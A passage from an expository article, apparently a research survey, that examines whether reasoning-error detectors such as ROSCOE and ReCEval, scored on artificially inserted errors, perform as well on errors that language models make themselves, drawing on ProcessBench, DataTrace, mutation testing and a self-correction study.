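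The third design alters activations instead of text, so that the model writes the error itself. CRV altered activations to repair errors, and the reverse change, strengthening the multiplication feature, might make a model multiply too early. Subtracting the critique vector may already have induced errors. It reduced R1-8B's score on 30 competition problems from 15 to 12, but such a small difference could be chance, and the score doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

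A detector could learn to recognise the altered activation rather than the reasoning error. A test would therefore need altered steps that remain correct as well as altered steps that go wrong. Random shifts of the same size, like those Tsui used for comparison, could supply many of the correct steps.

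## Whether results on inserted errors hold for errors models make themselves

Suppose detector A has a Somers' D of 0.9 on inserted errors and detector B has 0.6. A developer checking a model's own reasoning might conclude that A will separate sound chains from faulty ones almost perfectly, that A will do better than B, and that the test covered the errors the model makes. Each of these conclusions can be true while the others are false. If A falls to 0.4 on natural errors and B to 0.2, A still does better than B but no longer separates the chains almost perfectly. If the model mostly makes a kind of error that nobody inserted, the scores on inserted errors are weak evidence of how useful A will be.

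The best evidence comes from papers that ran the same detectors on both inserted errors and errors models made themselves. Scores from different papers usually can't be compared, because the papers differ in too many ways besides the kind of error.

### How far the scores fall

Golovneva and colleagues tested ROSCOE on their six datasets with inserted errors and on five sets of chains that models had written. Expert annotators took about two and a half minutes per chain to mark the errors in the model-written sets. These sets came from GSM8K, DROP, e-SNLI, CosmosQA and SemEval. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a paragraph. In e-SNLI, the model explains whether one sentence follows from another. CosmosQA and SemEval test commonsense understanding of everyday stories.

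The table gives the highest D among the ROSCOE scores that don't need a correct chain, then the results for the similarity group alone. "Before" and "after" refer to the embedding model before and after fine-tuning on chains with inserted errors.

| Dataset | Chains | Best ROSCOE result | Similarity group, before | Similarity group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 210 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
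| GSM8K | 200 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.514 |
| e-SNLI | 151 | 0.799 | 0.531 | 0.530 |
| CosmosQA | 195 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.593 |
| SemEval | 209 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.411 |

The best results on errors models make themselves range from 0.54 to 0.82, compared with 0.79 to 1.00 on inserted errors. Both ranges are too optimistic because they include only the best results.

Fine-tuning on inserted errors helped ROSCOE considerably with some of those errors, but there is little sign in the last two columns that it helped with natural ones. After fine-tuning, the similarity group's result on natural errors rose slightly on one set, stayed the same on another and fell on three. The maxima before and after may come from different errors, so the size of each decline isn't reliable.

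Prasad and colleagues used the human labels for GSM8K and DROP to test ReCEval. Here are the results for hallucinations, the error on which ReCEval had its clearest lead over ROSCOE in EB-challenge:

| Detector | EB-challenge (inserted) | GSM8K (natural) | DROP (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCEval correctness | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| ROSCOE alignment | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| ROSCOE similarity | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
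| ROSCOE logical inference | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| CTC | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| BARTScore | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.01 | 0.17 | −0.28 |

ReCEval's results on GSM8K were also low for more common errors. D was 0.37 for steps that contradict the problem text, 0.25 for faulty deductions and 0.21 for mistakes about general knowledge. All three are far below the 0.89 a developer might have expected.

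### Why realism alone can't explain the gap

The natural sets differ from EB-challenge in several ways besides the origin of their errors, and some of these differences could lower D even for an excellent detector. The results therefore don't show that inserted errors are easy because they are artificial.

The number of errors is very small. Only eight of the 200 GSM8K chains contain a hallucination, and only four of the 210 DROP chains do. If m chains have an error and n don't, the D of a useless detector varies by chance with a standard deviation of

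√[(m + n + 1) / (3 · m · n)]

For hallucinations, this is 0.21 on GSM8K and 0.29 on DROP. The difference between ReCEval's 0.28 and 0.49 could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 0.89 to 0.28 is probably too large for that.

Natural chains can also contain several errors, whereas each faulty chain in EB-challenge has exactly one. A test for hallucinations requires a detector to separate hallucinated chains from all others, including those with a different error. A detector that recognises every faulty chain but can't tell one kind of error from another would rank hallucinated chains below every clean chain, but would only guess when the other chain is faulty too. Its D would therefore equal the share of non-hallucinated chains that have no error.

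On DROP, 109 of the 210 chains have a missing step. At most four of these also contain a hallucination, so at least 105 of the 206 comparison chains are faulty. The imaginary detector's D could therefore be at most 101/206 = 0.49, which is also ReCEval's result. On GSM8K, where 81 chains have a missing step, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.62. The match on DROP may be a coincidence, because ReCEval doesn't necessarily react to missing steps. But a D of 0.49 on DROP doesn't mean the same thing as it does on EB-challenge.

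Uncertain labels lower the measured D further. The annotators in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study often disagreed about where an error was, and less often about whether there was one. If two of the eight hallucination labels in GSM8K were wrong and those chains had no other errors, a detector with a true D of 0.89 would have a measured D of about 0.67.

The tasks differ as well. EntailmentBank's chains are deductions from stated facts, which suit an entailment model. GSM8K's steps contain calculations, and Prasad and colleagues say they didn't design their scores for arithmetic. Fewer than 20% of the DROP chains have more than one step, so most have no intermediate conclusion to check.

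Short chains can also make a detector look better than it is. ROSCOE's repetition scores had a D of 0.48 for irrelevant content in EB-challenge but 0.80 for redundant content in DROP. As in EQASC, these scores may mainly have reflected chain length, because a chain with a redundant step probably has at least two steps. A detector may therefore be able to rely on shortcuts such as length even when the errors are natural.

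Some results are even stranger because the errors are rare. ROSCOE's contradiction scores had a D of −0.04 for inserted repetitions in EB-regular but 0.98 for natural ones in GSM8K. Only two GSM8K chains contain a repetition, and they may have scored badly for some other reason.

To isolate the effect of realism, a researcher could collect one model's chains for a single set of problems, insert errors into the correct ones and leave the wrong ones unchanged. The inserted errors should match the natural ones in kind, position and number per chain. Annotators who didn't know which errors were natural would label both groups. Neither Golovneva and colleagues nor Prasad and colleagues made this comparison, so their results show that a detector can score high on inserted errors and much lower elsewhere, but not how much of the drop occurs because the errors were inserted.

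### Whether the best detector stays the best

ReCEval ranks first for hallucinations in all three columns of the table above, and its lead is meaningful on EB-challenge but not on GSM8K. Of the 28 pairs that the eight detectors form, 23 are in the same order on GSM8K as on EB-challenge, three are reversed and two are tied on one of the sets. On DROP, 23 pairs keep their EB-challenge order and four are reversed. The detectors' ranking therefore carries over better than their scores do, although the same few hallucinated chains affect all of the comparisons.

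Much of this agreement comes from easy distinctions, such as that between ReCEval and a count of shared word pairs. A developer would more often have to choose between detectors that look similar. ROSCOE's alignment group did much better than its similarity group on EB-challenge, but worse on both natural sets. This reversal disappears if the two groups' names were mistakenly swapped in the EB-challenge results, as they may have been for EB-regular.

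Redundancy is an example that doesn't depend on the names. On irrelevant content in EB-challenge, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.54. On redundant content in DROP, one group had a D of 0.80 and the other had −0.57, meaning the second group usually gave the redundant chains better scores. The comparison uses 25 redundant chains, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It could not have been predicted from the results on inserted errors.

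### Natural errors with first-error labels

ProcessBench is the usual test of how well detectors locate natural errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by a range of language models to problems from four maths datasets, and it leaves out solutions on which too few of the human experts agreed. Some of the faulty solutions reach the right answer, so a detector can't rely on the answer alone. Gadetsky and colleagues treat the benchmark as the most direct test of a process reward model's ability to find errors.

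Because other models wrote the solutions, ProcessBench suits detectors that judge text, but it can't fully test one that monitors activations while a model makes its own mistake. Excluding disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable but removes many borderline cases, which a detector would meet in use.

Other sets, such as REVEAL's commonsense chains, go beyond mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is correct or identified its errors.

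ProcessBench and PRMBench, which has inserted errors, both consist of maths solutions and test individual steps, so they are more alike than EB-challenge and GSM8K. Some detectors tested on both rank in the same order on each. OpenAI's o1-mini scores higher than GPT-4o on both benchmarks, and R-PRM, by She and colleagues, scores higher than a PRM trained on the same human labels.

The size of a lead is less stable. o1-mini's lead is much smaller on PRMBench, though the two scoring formulas differ. A developer who had seen only the PRMBench scores might reasonably have chosen GPT-4o if it were slightly cheaper.

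Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to where the errors came from. Skywork-PRM-7B has two published PRMBench scores, which probably differ because of the threshold, and the lower one would put it last in the benchmark's main comparison. A researcher would have to rule out a change in settings this large before attributing a change in rank to natural errors.

### Rankings on seeded and real faults

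Researchers in other fields have compared seeded faults with real ones more directly. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested AI agents that diagnose faulty data pipelines. A pipeline is a series of programs that collect, convert and combine data, for example to produce a company's daily revenue figure. The agent sees a symptom, such as a wrong total, and has to name the table, query or other object that caused it. This resembles tracing a wrong answer to the first wrong step, although the agent examines a database rather than a written argument.

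The researchers inserted faults such as duplicate keys and missing values. They also collected real incidents from software records and kept those they could reproduce before the recorded repair but not after it. They made two comparisons with three models each. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the agent named the right object:

| Comparison | Model | Inserted faults | Real faults |
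|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real incidents | GPT-5 | 43 | 70 |
| 10 real incidents | GPT-5-mini | 19 | 45 |
| 10 real incidents | GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 10 |
| 40 real incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 97.4 |
| 40 real incidents | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| 40 real incidents | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 0 |

The models keep their order in both comparisons. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six for a single comparison, or one time in 36 for two independent ones, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. GPT-4o-mini's scores also come from only 20 attempts at real faults, two of which succeeded.

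Detection scores on inserted errors don't carry over to errors models make themselves. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on real errors than on inserted ones, so inserted errors aren't always easier to detect. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 41% of the inserted errors but almost none of the real ones. No single correction could convert scores on inserted errors into scores on real errors, because some models score higher on real errors and others score lower.

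The real and inserted faults in the smaller comparison were of completely different kinds. Almost all the real ones were logic errors, in which a query runs normally but doesn't compute what its writer intended, and none of the inserted ones were. Kwok and colleagues conclude that inserting faults widens the range of a test but doesn't reproduce the faults that occur naturally. In the larger comparison, the inserted faults also covered more kinds of database than the real ones did, so the two sets again differed in more than their source.

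The largest body of evidence comes from mutation testing, the software method described earlier. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more artificial changes also tended to catch more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the program the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught additional artificial changes.

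That result supports using seeded faults to compare test suites. It doesn't imply that a suite that catches 90% of the seeded faults will catch 90% of the real ones, and more than a quarter of the real faults had no such link to the artificial changes. The analogy with detectors of reasoning errors is also loose. Many detectors react to wording, length or similarity, which usually can't help a test suite find a seeded fault because a software test runs the program and compares its output with the correct one.

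### Whether the inserted kinds are the ones that occur

The human labels for ROSCOE's five natural sets also indicate which errors models made in 2022. The table adds up the counts for all 965 chains and compares them with ROSCOE's best D for the matching rules in EntailmentBank. A chain can appear in several rows.

| Error | Natural chains with it | ROSCOE's best D on inserted versions |
|---|---|---|
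| Missing step | 396 (41%) | 0.437 |
| Factuality | 165 (17%) | 0.955 (negation), 0.365 (replaced entities) |
| Coherency and logic | 159 (16%) | 0.937 (shuffled steps), 0.672 (swapped steps) |
| Redundancy | 86 (9%) | no rule |
| Commonsense | 85 (9%) | no rule used on EntailmentBank |
| Grammar | 31 (3%) | 0.752 |
| Hallucination | 27 (3%) | 0.851 |
| Repetition | 10 (1%) | 0.919 |
| Arithmetic | 10 (1%) | no rule used on EntailmentBank |

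Missing steps were by far the most common error, and Golovneva and colleagues found that ROSCOE couldn't identify them consistently across datasets. Prasad and colleagues left missing steps out of EB-regular and EB-challenge. The detectors did very well on repetitions and hallucinations, but these were rare.

Inserted and natural errors can share a category name but differ in kind. ROSCOE inserts coherency errors by reordering correct steps, whereas the human-annotated coherency category includes conclusions that lack support or contradict an earlier statement. A detector could therefore recognise every shuffled chain and still be unable to judge any of the natural errors in that category.

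These proportions shouldn't be applied to current models. Most of the chains came from GPT-3, many were only a sentence or two long, and the annotators counted a step as missing if adding it would have made the argument well supported. Reasoning models now write far longer chains, which may have fewer missing steps and more repetition. Even for the older models, the mix of errors depends on the task. A commonsense error appeared in 58 of the 200 GSM8K chains, but in only one of the 209 SemEval chains.

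Research on summarization has found a similar mismatch. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared errors inserted by rules like FactCC's with errors people had marked in model-written summaries. The simple inserted errors didn't reflect the mistakes models made on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries that reword their sources heavily. Human labels marking the exact location of an error were also more useful than inserted errors for training a detector.

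A kind of error can be missing from a test because nobody thought of it or because no rule can produce it. Researchers can reduce the first problem by reading a sample of the model's own reasoning chains before they write the rules, as Golovneva and colleagues did. But they need to recheck their list of error types when the model or the task changes.

### When the inserted errors match the model's own

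If poor coverage were the only problem, inserting the exact errors a model makes should solve it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues came close to testing this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025). They wanted to teach small models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

They used two tasks that a program can check completely, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. To multiply 1234 by 5678, for example, a correct chain calculates four partial products and adds them up. One step is 9872 + 86,380 = 96,252. The researchers replaced it with three steps:

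1. The model reads a wrong sum, 106,252, caused by an incorrect carry.
2. It learns to write "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. It learns to write the correct sum, 96,252.

The researchers rewarded the model only for the second and third steps, so that it wouldn't learn to make the mistake. One fifth of the training chains contained one to four such errors. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of each model only on clean chains.

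The inserted errors followed six rules for multiplication, based on the mistakes of models trained on clean chains. The rules included adding or dropping a carry, changing one digit and replacing two neighbouring digits. To compare inserted errors with real ones, 100 wrong chains were collected from each of three models, and 10,000 errors were generated for the step where each chain first went wrong. The model's exact mistake appeared at least once among them in 95% to 99% of cases.

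This definition of coverage is generous, because an error that the rules produce only 0.03% of the time has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers therefore also estimated how often the rules produced each exact mistake. The probability was above 15% for about 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, a close match given how many wrong numbers are possible, and for about 30% of Gemma 3's.

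To test the trained models, the researchers cut each chain off immediately after its first error and let the model continue. The natural errors came from the copy trained on clean chains. The table gives the results that the paper states in figures:

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected it | 99% | 40% |
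| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised the error | 94% | 8% |

Recognition declined even though the task and format stayed the same. Different problems, extra errors and disagreement between annotators might explain the decline for ReCEval, but they can't explain this one. Qwen2.5 retained the most recognition in multiplication, where the rules matched its errors most closely, but two models are too few to show that a closer match caused the smaller decline. The coverage check applied only to multiplication, so some of the fall from 94% to 8% in Sudoku could be due to errors that the rules didn't cover.

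Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to context. A program can insert a kind of error that a model makes, but in a place where the model wouldn't make it. Suppose a model drops a carry in one addition out of 50. If the program picks additions at random, 98% of the inserted carry errors will be in sums that the model can do. This is the problem of surprise from the previous section. It fits the behaviour of the trained models, which almost always repeated the same wrong step when they recognised an error but failed to correct it.

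The effect on accuracy was mixed, so the paper's title is a little too strong. Training on inserted errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 by about ten points but didn't help Gemma 3. The researchers also asked language models to write more realistic errors, but the models often announced the mistake or made one that looked unnatural.

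Inserted errors that fail to teach a skill can still properly measure it in a detector that acquired it elsewhere, so the low accuracy gains don't show whether inserted errors are a valid test. The recognition rates are more relevant, because the trained model acts as a detector when it decides whether to write "I made a mistake." They show that a detector trained on the same rules as the test can score 94% on that test and 8% on natural errors.

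The decline could be smaller for a detector that has never seen the rules, since it has no advantage from practice with inserted errors to lose. It could also be smaller for a detector that is a different model from the writer, because it may be able to do the sums that the writer gets wrong. Wu and colleagues tested neither case. They also didn't count false alarms, so a model that reported errors too readily would have a high recognition rate. Applying their procedure to several independent detectors, with correct steps included, would show much more directly how well tests with inserted errors predict performance on natural ones.
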